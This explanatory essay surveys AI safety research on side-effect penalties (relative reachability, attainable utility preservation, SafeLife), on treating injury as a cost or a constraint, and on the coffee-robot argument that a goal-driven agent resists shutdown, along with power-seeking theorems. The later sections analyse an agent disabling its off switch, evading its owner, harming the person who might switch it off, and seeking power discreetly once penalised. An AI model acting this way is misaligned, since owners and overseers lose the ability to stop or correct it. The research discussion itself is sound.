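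In one world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a box blocks the robot's way to a goal worth 50 points, and the robot loses 1 point for each step. On the shortest path, it pushes the box into a corner, where nobody can get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the side and could still push it back. Leike and colleagues gave each world a second score, hidden from the robot. In this world, that score deducts 5 points for a box against a wall and 10 for a box in a corner. They trained two standard learning programs, A2C and Rainbow, on their worlds. Both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden score in worlds where the two scores differed. Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither program had any mechanism for avoiding side effects.

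The reachability penalty did not help with the box. Even after the gentle push, the robot can only return the box by ending up on the other side of it, so it cannot restore the exact starting position on either path. Both paths therefore received the maximum penalty, and the robot took the shorter one.

Krakovna and colleagues replaced this measure with relative reachability, which compares the current state with the baseline across every state in the world:

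d = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s′ₜ; s) − R(sₜ; s), 0)

Here S is the set of all states, and the sum runs over every state s in S. If the robot could reach all 100 states from the baseline and can now reach only 60, the penalty is about 0.4. The penalty is now larger for a hundred broken vases than for one, and larger for a box in the corner than for a box that has moved aside. The robot learned the safe path with all three baselines.

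The sum gives every state equal weight, although people value some far more than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the weights from human feedback. The formula also requires knowing how reachable each state is from every other, which they acknowledge nobody can compute exactly outside very small worlds.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces the list of states with a set of other objectives that the robot might have had. For each of these auxiliary objectives i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the robot could expect under i if it took action a now and then pursued i as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much an action changes these prospects compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

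penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The robot then maximises R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a)/scale(s), where λ sets the strength of the penalty and scale(s) is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). A broken vase is bad for every objective that involves vases, including whatever the owner really wants, so the designer doesn't need to know what the owner wants. The experiments used 30 random auxiliary objectives by default, but five were enough.

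Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalises a robot for becoming more capable as well as less capable. Turner and colleagues chose this partly because a robot that avoids shutdown gains options, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains as well as losses can interfere more with desirable changes.

Too high a weight also stops this robot. In their worlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, so the robot can no longer pursue any auxiliary objective. The penalty then equals the scale, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, the robot never finished, just as the tea robot stays in the kitchen when β is above 1.

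Turner and colleagues tested variants of their method in five small worlds. The full version, which simulated future effects and used the stepwise baseline, behaved well in all five. With the starting state as the baseline, the robot blocked a pallet that was on its way to a person, and with the ordinary inaction baseline, it put the rescued vase back on the belt. Relative reachability failed in two worlds, but the researchers expected it to pass all five if it used the stepwise baseline and also counted gains, so they credited most of their improvement to those two changes rather than to the auxiliary objectives.

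### Rewarding the robot for future tasks

In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues started from the reason a side effect matters. Someone may want to put flowers in the vase tomorrow. They treated the current errand as the first of two tasks, the second still unknown, and gave the robot an extra reward for leaving the world in a state where it could do the second one well:

extra reward(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

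F(i) is the probability of future task i, and Vᵢ(s) is how quickly the robot could complete that task from state s, on a scale from 0 to 1. D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and a small number, 1 − γ, before that. Each possible state of the world was the goal of one future task, and all the future tasks were equally likely.

This brought the sushi problem back. Once the customer has eaten the dish, the robot can't complete any future task that involves it, so the robot took it away. The researchers corrected this by imagining a second robot that does nothing during the current task. The real robot earns the extra reward for a future task only if both robots could complete it, and the slower robot determines the amount. The customer eats the sushi when the robot is idle, so the idle robot couldn't complete a future task involving it, and the real robot earns no extra reward for saving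 the dish.

They prove that, in worlds without chance events, this version never gives the robot a reason to interfere. In such worlds it also creates the same incentives as relative reachability, so its main contribution is to derive from principles a penalty that they had earlier put together in a more ad hoc way.

The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per episode. In the coin worlds, movable boxes are in the robot's way as it collects coins, and the side effect is leaving a box where nobody can move it.

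| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with idle robot, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with idle robot, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method worked perfectly where it could run, but it ran out of memory with only three boxes and three coins. The approximate version used a neural network to estimate the values and removed about two thirds of the side effects in the largest world, which is still tiny compared with a kitchen.

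Chance events are a further difficulty. Suppose a visitor who walks through the room has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over the vase. The robot should not stop the visitor in the cases where the vase would fall, and it should not break the vase itself in the other 90 per cent. To follow this rule, it would have to know in advance whether the visitor was going to knock the vase over. A simulator can replay the same random events with an idle robot, but nobody can do that in a house.

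### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) moved the problem to a larger and less predictable world. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell on a grid lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread across the board. The agent's task is to build patterns in marked squares or remove red patterns. Green patterns correspond to the vase because they are fragile, often in the way, and have no effect on the reward. Each type of task had 100 test levels on a 26-by-26 grid. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the cells after the agent's run with how they would have developed without the agent.

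They trained agents with a simple penalty of λ for every cell that differed from the starting state. The figures below are fractions of the highest possible value. Yellow patterns appear only in the third task and grow at random from cells called spawners, so they show a disturbance of about 0.1 even when the agent leaves them alone.

| Task | λ | Task done | Green disturbed | Yellow disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
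| Building | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | – |
| Removing | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| | 2.0 | 0.53 | 0.10 | – |
| Removing, with spawners | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Much as in the tea errand, agents on the static boards did less damage and less work as the penalty grew. On the boards with spawners, the sushi problem recurred on a larger scale. At λ = 0.5, the disturbance of yellow patterns rose from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents kept destroying new growth to return the board to its starting state. At λ = 1.5, they did almost nothing. In a separate test where agents only had to find the exit, a penalty of 0.1 cut their success rate from 64 per cent to 7 per cent without reducing the damage to green patterns.

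Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) then tried attainable utility preservation on SafeLife in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary objective. They trained a small network to compress each view of the board into one number, which served as the reward for that objective. The comparison below is with the same learning method without a penalty.

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
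|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | higher | 28% |
| Removing | about equal | about 75% |
| Building, more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Building, with spawners | 111% | 39% |

These results were much better than the simple penalty's on boards with spawners, where agents trained that way usually earned no reward. On two of the static tasks, though, the simple penalty prevented more damage. The gain also varied between experiments. In a separate set of runs on the first task, the default settings gave 98 per cent of the reward and just over half the side effects.

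Surprisingly, a penalty can increase the reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that it happened to guide learning towards good behaviour. A penalty could not increase an optimal agent's reward, which would already be as high as possible, but these agents were far from optimal. The researchers also tested the agents on the same levels they had trained on, which made the trials more forgiving. Again, a large enough penalty made the agent stop moving.

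Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, have since adapted the idea to language-model agents that edit code and play text-based games, replacing the auxiliary objectives with scores from weaker evaluators. They find that the original method offers no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety.

### Whether the vase is still a good example

These experiments count against the view that only a complete list of things to protect can keep the vase safe. The SafeLife agents' objectives did not mention green cells, yet the agents with the better penalty disturbed fewer of them. At least on a small board, an objective that does not mention vases can be safe for them if it also penalises the loss of options.

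But each method worked only where its designers had chosen a suitable baseline, measure and weight, and researchers found most of the failures in environments built to expose them. The sushi, the belt and the door are examples of how a penalty can go wrong, and the 2018 paper does not claim to list every way.

Lost options are also only a rough measure of harm. If a robot tidies its owner's keys into an unfamiliar drawer, it can put them back in seconds, so a penalty based on the robot's own options would be tiny even if the owner misses her train. Such a penalty would count an injury to a person only by the options the injury removes, which poorly reflects the harm the tea robot does to the baby. A robot that had learned from people how much they value vases and keys might not need this penalty.

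All these penalties also assume that the robot's model of the world includes the thing at risk. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a robot vacuum cleaner in Florida that ran over animal faeces and kept cleaning, smearing the mess around the house. They attribute such accidents to the robot's incomplete knowledge of its surroundings. If its model could not represent a smeared floor, a penalty would not have counted the smearing as a change, whichever baseline it used.

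## The tea robot and the baby: injury as a cost or as a prohibition

A robot that scores only tea would run over a baby in the corridor as readily as it would break a vase, but people treat the two differently. The vase's owner could probably name a sum that would make up for losing it, while most parents would refuse to name one for the baby. If injury is just a much larger cost than a broken vase, the robot may accept it for a large enough gain. But if it is a different kind of harm, it calls for a hard constraint, a condition that the robot may not break whatever the gain.

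A penalty for injury and a ban on it are hard to tell apart when the outcome is certain. One errand brings a few cups of tea at most, so any penalty that outweighs a few cups stops the robot from running over the baby as surely as a ban would. The robot behaves differently under the two rules when it can't be sure whether it will hurt anyone, as is the case on every trip.

### One chance in a million

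Suppose that each trip for a cup of tea carries a one-in-a-million risk of injuring someone, perhaps because the baby crawls out from behind a door faster than the robot can brake. A designer could set a finite penalty for injury, set an infinite one, or limit the risk the robot may take.

If each injury carries a penalty of 100,000 cups, the expected penalty is 100,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1 cup per trip. The tea is worth 1 cup, so the robot goes. It would stay in the kitchen if the risk of injury rose above 1 in 100,000.

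An infinite penalty for injury rules out the trip, since a millionth of infinity is still infinite. It also rules out a trip a thousand times safer, and because both trips get the same score, the robot can't rank them. If standing in the kitchen also carries some risk, because somebody might fall over the robot, every option has an expected score of minus infinity. The designer could fix this by having the robot compare actions on injury risk first and use tea only to break ties, but it would then make tea only if no other action were safer, even by one chance in a billion.

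Self-driving cars in Boston had a mild form of this problem. Their developers had programmed them not to run into obstacles, so they stopped when seagulls refused to move. Saisubramanian and colleagues report that the remedy was to add the knowledge that a car can edge forward and startle the birds.

With a risk limit, the robot may take any action whose chance of injury is below a fixed level, say 1 in 100,000, and it chooses among those actions by considering only the tea. The one-cup trip is well below the limit. The table adds two errands for which the limit and the finite penalty lead to different choices.

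| Trip | Penalty of 100,000 cups | Infinite penalty | Limit of 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cup, risk 1 in 1,000,000 | goes (costs 0.1, gains 1) | stays | goes |
| A hundred cups for a party, risk 1 in 20,000 | goes (costs 5, gains 100) | stays | stays |
| A teaspoon worth 0.1 cup, risk 1 in 200,000 | stays (costs 0.5, gains 0.1) | stays | goes |

Under the finite penalty, a large benefit can justify a larger risk of injury, as in the party example. Anyone who thinks injury is different in kind from other harms will object to this. The teaspoon example shows a weakness of the limit. The robot gives no weight to risks below it, so it will endanger people slightly for almost no benefit.

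Neither treatment prevents all injuries when a fleet of robots makes many trips. At a million of the one-cup trips a day, the fleet causes an average of one injury a day, with about a 63 per cent chance of at least one on any given day. It still scores well, with a million cups delivered and an expected penalty of 100,000. A manufacturer willing to accept an average of one injury in a hundred days would have to cut either the risk per trip to 1 in 100 million or the number of trips to 10,000 a day.

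### A limit that works like a budget

The formal version of a risk limit is a constrained MDP, which adds to the total reward a second total with a ceiling on it:

maximise E[Σ R] subject to E[Σ C] ≤ d

Here R is the task reward, C is 1 when an injury happens and 0 otherwise, and d is the highest expected number of injuries the designer allows. Making more tea doesn't raise d, so d is a hard limit. But it limits the expected number of injuries, so an injury can still happen without violating it.

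In the tea errand, the short route is worth 0.99 cups and the long one 0.97. Suppose that the short route carries an injury risk of 2 in a million, the long one carries none, and the designer allows an average risk of 1 in a million per trip. The best policy takes the short route on a random half of its trips, which averages 0.98 cups and uses up the whole allowance. An optimiser will generally use up a risk allowance if doing so yields more tea, so the designer should set the allowance, d, at a level she would accept every day.

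The ceiling also implies a penalty for each injury. Switching from the long route to the short one gains 0.02 cups per trip and causes 2 extra injuries per million trips, or 10,000 cups gained per extra injury. A robot with a penalty of 10,000 cups per injury would be indifferent between the routes. If the long route were worth only 0.79 cups, the same ceiling would imply a penalty of 100,000 cups. Fixing the ceiling therefore limits the risk but lets the implied penalty vary, while fixing the penalty lets the risk vary.

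Saisubramanian and colleagues describe a stricter constraint, a method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) that restricts which features of its surroundings the robot may alter. The method covers only side effects that are certain to follow from an action, so it needs no threshold for an acceptable chance of harm.

Trial-and-error learning is another reason to prefer constraints. A robot that learns this way discovers a penalty only by incurring it, so even if it injures someone only once in a million trips, it has to hurt somebody before it can learn from the penalty. In *Social Impact*, a section of their AI textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth describe a coffee-delivery robot that might try hitting people while it explores and receive a negative reward only afterwards. They conclude that it should explore only within a "safety-constrained environment".

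### Absolute bans under uncertainty

Moral philosophers have argued over the same choice. Absolutist theories hold that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do. Robert Nozick called such limits on what one may do to other people "side constraints". *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith, 2006) asks what an absolutist should do without knowing whether an act is of the forbidden kind. Its example is a skier who is endangering several people's lives, perhaps on purpose, and can be stopped only by killing him.

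Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, distinguishes three ways a ban could handle risk. With zero risk tolerance, the ban applies whenever there is any chance of breaking it. The robot with the infinite penalty follows this rule. Huemer objects that almost any action has some chance of being almost any kind of act. If breaking a promise is absolutely wrong, then everything is forbidden, because anything one does might break a promise one has forgotten.

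With maximal risk tolerance, the ban applies only when a violation is certain, which is hardly ever the case. It would not stop a robot from driving at full speed towards a baby, even if the chance of hurting the baby were 99.9 per cent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* opens with a case by Jackson that shows the problem with ignoring such chances. A doctor treating a minor skin complaint can prescribe a drug that will probably relieve it, or one of two other drugs. One of those two would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, but she can't tell which is which. A ban on killing that applied only when death was certain would not stop her from gambling on the cure.

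The remaining answer is a threshold, like the robot's limit of 1 in 100,000. Huemer objects that two acts can each fall just below the threshold but together exceed it. If two trips each carry a 0.9 in 100,000 risk of injuring someone, the robot may make either one, whether or not it makes the other, but making both carries a risk of about 1.8 in 100,000.

An optimiser could exploit a risk limit that applies to each action separately. Suppose the only way to the desk carries a risk of 3 in 100,000, which the limit is supposed to rule out. The robot could divide the journey into four stages, each with a risk of 0.75 in 100,000, and still complete the errand.

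The obvious repair is to apply the limit to whole sequences of acts. Huemer replies with the example of a court system that convicts only when the chance that the defendant is innocent is a thousandth of the limit. That seems more than cautious enough, but over millions of trials the system's total risk of convicting an innocent person will almost certainly exceed the limit, so the repaired rule forbids it. The tea robot would have to stop much sooner. If it makes five trips a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of injuring the baby, the eleventh trip, on the third morning, would take its total risk over a limit of 1 in 100,000.

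It is also unclear whose acts should count. If other agents' acts count, a new robot might not be allowed to do anything because older robots have used up the permitted risk. If only the agent's own acts count, the standard depends on who is acting. Huemer imagines a juror who must require 99 per cent certainty of guilt instead of 95 because she has already helped to convict someone who had a 4 per cent chance of being innocent. A manufacturer could also get round a per-robot limit by replacing its robots often.

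Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Smith in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* (2008) that constraints protect individual people, so risks to different people should not be added together. On this view, a million trips past a million different babies are acceptable if each baby's risk is small, which fits how people think about cars and medicines. Huemer gives a counterexample to a rule of this kind, one that forbids exposing anyone to a risk above 10 per cent. A soldier can end a war either by shooting one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being innocent, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it, killing a million innocent people. The rule forbids shooting the man but allows the soldier to let a city be destroyed, because no citizen faces more than a 10 per cent risk. A limit on each person's risk therefore needs to be combined with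 a limit on the total risk.

Another approach is to forbid only intended harm. In its absolute form, the doctrine of double effect forbids deliberately harming the innocent but sometimes allows harm that is foreseen but not intended. This wouldn't protect the baby, because the robot's plan doesn't depend on hurting it and would work just as well if the corridor were empty. The ban would apply only if the robot hurt someone as a means to its end, such as to keep them away from its stop button.

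Huemer's own solution is to give up infinite weights. If a violation that is sure to happen counts against an act with weight W, one with probability p counts with weight p × W. This is the robot's finite penalty, and the four-stage trick doesn't avoid it, because the penalty applies to each stage. Huemer adds that W can be so large that only extreme circumstances outweigh it. The question is still open, since Smith's *How to Model Lexical Priority* sets out an enriched decision theory meant to keep the absolute priority of some duties while avoiding all the known problems.

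With a finite penalty of 100,000 cups per injury, the robot would take an action certain to injure someone if it secured 100,001 cups. A trip in this kitchen earns at most one cup, so the penalty rules out every trip with an injury risk above 1 in 100,000 and works like a limit. But a single decision can affect many trips. If a software update made the whole fleet faster, producing 200,000 more cups and one more injury a day, the gain would outweigh the penalty. A designer who finds that unacceptable needs a limit on injury risk across the fleet as well as a penalty on each trip.

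### Someone has collapsed on the way

The robot may also encounter a danger it did not cause. Suppose that, while carrying the tea, it finds a man unconscious on the floor. If it walks past, he has a 50 per cent chance of surviving. If it puts the tea down and calls for help, his chance rises to 80 per cent, but the tea is wasted. The table compares four objectives. The third has an impact penalty of 0.1 per unit of change, measured against what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. It counts the tea as 1 unit and the man's survival as 1,000.

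| Objective | Walk past | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Tea only | 1 | 0 |
| Tea, minus 100,000 for each injury the robot causes | 1 | 0 |
| Tea, minus the impact penalty | 0.9 | −30 |
| Tea, minus 100,000 for each death, whatever the cause | −49,999 | −20,000 |

Only the last robot helps. The second walks past because it didn't cause the collapse, and it would do the same under an absolute ban on causing injury. If the third walks past, the man is no better or worse off than if it had stayed in the kitchen, so it is penalized only for delivering the tea. Helping would raise his chance of survival by 30 percentage points, which adds 300 units of unwanted change to its penalty.

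The third row presents the designer with a conflict. To protect the baby, she should make harm to a person count as a very large change. But the more a life counts, the more the penalty discourages the robot from saving one. A penalty that counts only lost options, such as relative reachability, doesn't penalize the rescue, but it still gives the robot no reason to put down the tea.

The fourth objective solves the man's problem by making the robot responsible for everyone's safety. If the owner climbs a ladder with a 1 in 10,000 risk of a fatal fall, preventing the climb is worth 10 cups to the robot, so it has a reason to abandon the tea and block the ladder. Nozick's side constraints don't have this effect, because they restrict what an agent does without requiring it to minimise harm from other causes. A household robot probably needs both a strong reason not to injure people and a narrower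 duty to call for help, and someone has to specify where that duty ends.

A vase can also stand in the way of a rescue. Suppose the robot can reach the man quickly only by going through the plinth, and the time saved adds another 10 percentage points to his chance of survival. This gain is worth 10,000 cups to the fourth robot, so it would break the vase whether it counted for 1 cup or 1,000. A robot under a hard constraint never to break anything would have to take the long way round.

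An injury limit can obstruct first aid in the same way. If moving the man carries a 1 in 100 risk of hurting him, a limit of 1 in 100,000 forbids it, although the fourth robot would accept an expected loss of 1,000 cups to raise his chance of survival by 30 percentage points. The designer can add an exception for emergencies, but she has to foresee which emergencies to include, and the penalties for side effects were supposed to make that kind of list unnecessary.

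### Where others draw the line

Saisubramanian and colleagues classify side effects by seven properties, including severity. Severity ranges from mild effects that people can largely ignore to safety-critical failures that require the developer to suspend and redesign the system, such as a self-driving car failing to detect a construction worker's hand gestures. A car that splashes pedestrians by driving fast through puddles falls in the middle, where they conjecture that many side effects lie. The broken vase and the injured baby can share most of the other properties, since both harms may be irreversible and avoidable, and the robot may still deliver the tea in either case. They differ in severity, and therefore in remedy. A penalty can correct the splashing while the car stays in service, but a car that endangers life has to be suspended.

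That division depends on somebody noticing the danger before the robot is in people's homes. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner mistook the hair of a woman asleep on the floor for dust and caught it. According to Saisubramanian and colleagues, the problem emerged only after the product went on sale in Asia. Neither penalizing harm nor prohibiting it would have prevented this accident or the smeared floor in Florida.

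Poole and Mackworth write that a delivery robot should not run over cats, but if it works outdoors it may be unable to avoid running over ants. The example mixes two reasons, that a cat matters more than an ant and that a robot can steer around cats. A designer needs to separate these reasons, because a robot that can't avoid a baby should stop.

Legal liability treats injury partly as a cost, since the responsible party pays damages. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) reports a proposal by the legal scholar Lior that starts from the case of a child injured by a security robot in a shopping mall. Lior would hold a party liable if it created an excessive risk relative to the risk the victim created. A baby on the floor creates almost no risk, so the case against whoever is responsible for the robot would be strong. Unlike a penalty per injury, this test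 considers who imposes the risk on whom.

Safety engineers work mostly with limits. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO 13482, 2014) is an international standard for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that handle objects for people. It defines a safety-related speed limit as the highest speed a point on the robot may reach "without creating an unacceptable risk", and defines a force limit in the same way. The manufacturer can also define a safeguarded space around the robot, where a person's presence makes it slow down, change course or limit its force, and a smaller protective stop space, where a person's presence makes it halt. None of these definitions includes the value of the errand, so a robot built this way doesn't go faster when the tea is urgent.

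The task still matters earlier, when people set the limits. The standard defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and which risks are acceptable depends on the robot's application and intended use. A manufacturer therefore decides in advance how much danger the service justifies, and the robot can't change that decision during a trip. This rules out the party case in the earlier table, but a million trips would still produce the expected injury a day.

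In principle, the standard protects the vase too. Its "safety-related objects" are people, domestic animals and property, though which animals and property count depends on the robot's intended use. The standard covers hazards that arise from using the robot, so the collapsed man is outside its scope unless the robot hurt him. The draft second edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), narrows the scope "primarily to human safety" and excludes cleaning robots that other standards cover. In June 2026 ISO still listed the 2014 edition as current and the second edition as a final draft awaiting approval. The new edition may since have appeared, because a webinar by the testing company Intertek, *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*, refers to an updated 2026 standard.

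The 2014 edition gives no pain or injury limits for babies. It warns that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on such limits in collisions existed when ISO published it, and it mentions pain research on adults. It suggests that future editions might add more complete figures for other groups, including children.

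## The coffee robot: when a task gives a reason to avoid shutdown

In 2019 Russell restated the coffee argument as a toy Markov decision process. He was answering Yann LeCun, a neural network pioneer at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador. The two had just argued in an opinion piece that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. The exchange took place on Facebook and is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*.

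In Russell's model, the robot's only reward comes from fetching the coffee. A person has some probability, "however small", of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. The optimal policy then includes pressing the button.

The words "however small" hold only because the button costs the robot nothing, just as disabling the switch cost the tea robot nothing. Putting a price on interference shows when the robot would leave its switch alone. Let the coffee be worth 1, and let p be the chance that somebody switches the robot off before it delivers. Disabling the switch first brings that chance down to zero but costs c in time and effort, and the designer subtracts a further penalty h. The expected scores are:

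leave the switch alone: 1 − p

disable the switch: 1 − c − h

The robot disables the switch exactly when p is greater than c + h.

| Chance of shutdown, p | Cost, c | Penalty, h | Score if it leaves the switch | Score if it disables the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.89 |

In the first row, the robot disables the switch to gain 0.04. The penalty in the second row deters it, but the same penalty is too small in the third, where the owner has a 50% chance of pressing the switch. The penalty needed rises with p, which increases as the owner reaches for the switch. When she is certain to press it, only a penalty of at least 0.99 will deter the robot. The penalty needed also rises with the value of the task. If the errand is worth V instead of 1, the robot disables the switch when pV exceeds c +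 h, so a penalty large enough for a robot fetching coffee may be too small for one fetching medicine.

The robot has a reason to interfere only under three conditions:

- It must model the switch. If its model contains no switch, it takes p to be zero and sees nothing to gain.
- It must be able to affect the switch. If its attempt would work only one time in ten, it gains a tenth of 0.05, which is less than the cost of 0.01.
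- It must still have the task to finish. Once the coffee is on the desk, shutdown takes nothing away.

The robot could also reduce p without disabling the switch. Suppose it could take a back corridor where the owner can't catch it, which again lowers its score by 0.01. It would score 0.99 and receive no penalty, because the switch still works. The designer could penalise that corridor too, but she would then be writing the kind of list that failed to protect the vase.

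### Finished errands, weak drives and unlikely plans

LeCun first replied to Russell that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and that you can then turn it off. This matches the model's third condition. But in an emergency, an owner usually needs to turn the robot off while it is still working, as the tea robot's owner did.

Most household robots would also have another errand to do. Suppose the robot brings one cup a day for a year, and each morning there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that somebody switches it off for good before it delivers. For a single cup, that risk is far too small to justify the 0.11 penalty for disabling the switch. Over 365 days, the robot can expect about 306 cups if it leaves the switch alone and 365 if it disables it on the first morning, so it would take a penalty of about 59 cups to deter it. LeCun's reply therefore works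 only for a robot whose objective ends with each cup.

LeCun also called instrumental subgoals much weaker drives than hardwired objectives. Otherwise, he asked, how could one explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate others? But the strength of an instrumental goal depends on the situation. In the coffee model, staying on is worth pV, the reward the robot would expect to lose to shutdown. When p is 0.05, that is a twentieth of the coffee's value, and a small penalty outweighs it. If the owner's hand is already on the switch, p is close to 1, and the drive to stay on is almost as strong as the drive to get the coffee. The orangutan example is also evidence about dominance, which a solitary animal may seldom need, rather than about avoiding death.

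A similar point about strength arises in the debate over human extinction. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne are sympathetic to the view that AI systems might desire power, but not strongly enough to destroy humanity for it. They compare such systems to a state, which may seek power while giving some weight to the welfare of people in other countries. In the coffee model, that concern for others would be part of h.

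Zador questioned whether switching off the human is the optimal solution. He argued that unless the robot is omnipotent, killing people is risky, because they may retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have endless other ways to survive, such as putting a force field around its off switch. He compared Russell's solution to answering "find two numbers that add up to 4" with 642 and −638, which is correct but hardly natural.

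Adding retaliation to the model supports Zador. If attacking the owner creates a 30 per cent chance that other people will shut the robot down, the attack scores at most 0.7, compared with 0.95 for leaving the switch alone. Quietly disabling the switch still scores 0.99. Russell replied that pressing the button was optimal in the MDP he had defined, and that he also wanted to avoid a robot nobody could switch off. Zador has a good objection to the claim that the robot will kill. But with his force field he concedes that it will resist shutdown, and an owner who can't stop her robot is in danger whenever something else goes wrong.

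### From coffee to almost any goal

The same inequality holds for any task that a robot can't do while it is off, which is why Omohundro could make the argument in 2008 for intelligent systems in general. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned it into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides self-preservation, the usual candidates include acquiring resources and information, reasoning better and keeping one's final goals unchanged. Bostrom paired this with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A very capable machine might therefore have almost any final goal, but its intermediate goals could still be predictable.

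"A wide range" is vague, and Alexander Turner, who also developed attainable utility preservation, set out to replace it with a count. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; published at NeurIPS in 2021) examines which actions are optimal for most reward functions in a given environment.

A simplified version of their main example shows the method. A robot stands at a junction. One move switches it off for good, another leads to a room with one place where it can stay, and a third leads to a room with two such places. The robot is assumed to care only about its average reward over an endless future, so only where it ends up matters. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the four possible endings in 24 ways. Each ending gets the highest reward in six of them, so shutdown is the best choice in six and staying on is best in 18. Staying on is best more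 often because three of the four endings leave the robot on, not because survival has any special value.

Turner and colleagues call all the rearrangements of a reward function its orbit. They say that "most" reward functions favour one option over another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour the first option as favour the second. Their theorems guaranteed that at least half of each orbit would make it optimal to avoid shutdown in this example. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) raised the guarantee to three quarters, which matches the count of 18 in 24. In the video game Pac-Man, which has thousands of possible endings, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it optimal to die at once, according to the same paper.

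The theory also includes a measure of power, meaning the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the highest total reward the agent can expect from state s, γ sets how much later rewards count, and E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The formula leaves out R(s), the reward of the current state, because the agent can no longer change it. The first factor stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a robot that is off has a power of 1/2, because it can only receive the reward of that one state, which averages 1/2. A robot that can choose to stay in the better of two states has a power of 2/3.

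Turner and colleagues concluded from these results that agents which maximise average reward "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible". They also conjectured that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

The same theory suggests that most optimal policies for crossing a room with a vase in it would not break the vase immediately, since breaking it removes options. The theory covers every possible objective, including the many that reward an intact vase. The cleaning robot broke the vase because it had one particular objective, so a result that holds for most objectives may not hold for the one a robot is actually given.

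Turner and colleagues listed other limits. The theorems cover optimal policies in finite environments, while real agents see only part of their surroundings and seldom learn the best policy. Designers also try to choose good reward functions, so they are not equally likely to use every rearrangement in an orbit. Seeking power is also sometimes suboptimal for most reward functions. In one small environment, the move that leads to more power (3/4 rather than 2/3) is optimal for only a third of them.

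In a later part of his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner tried to move from optimal policies to learned ones. He has since come to think it is a misconception to treat a reward function as a statement of the agent's goal, as he did then. In his view, reward mostly determines how strongly each training example changes the network, and the trained agent need not have reward as its goal. A coffee robot trained with reward might learn only to walk to the machine and back, without ever estimating its chance of shutdown.

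He has also reviewed the Facebook debate and found it confused. He often agreed with Russell and with Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who moderated it, and thought that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he thought they should all have been discussing how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that training produces it, given a task environment and some beliefs about the agent's objective.

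*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) applies the coffee argument directly to trained systems. It quotes Russell's line and infers that even a policy with a goal as simple as fetching coffee would pursue survival as a subgoal. It also warns that penalising visible power-seeking may reward policies for seeking power discreetly. The argument assumes that training has given the policy a goal and the ability to plan for it, an assumption Turner came to question.

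### Whether a useful goal is one the robot will pursue

Bostrom's thesis infers what an agent will do from what would help it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that claims about what an agent will do are much harder to establish. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. The inference is valid for Russell's robot, which has only one goal. If a robot has several goals, we need to know what they are and how much each one counts.

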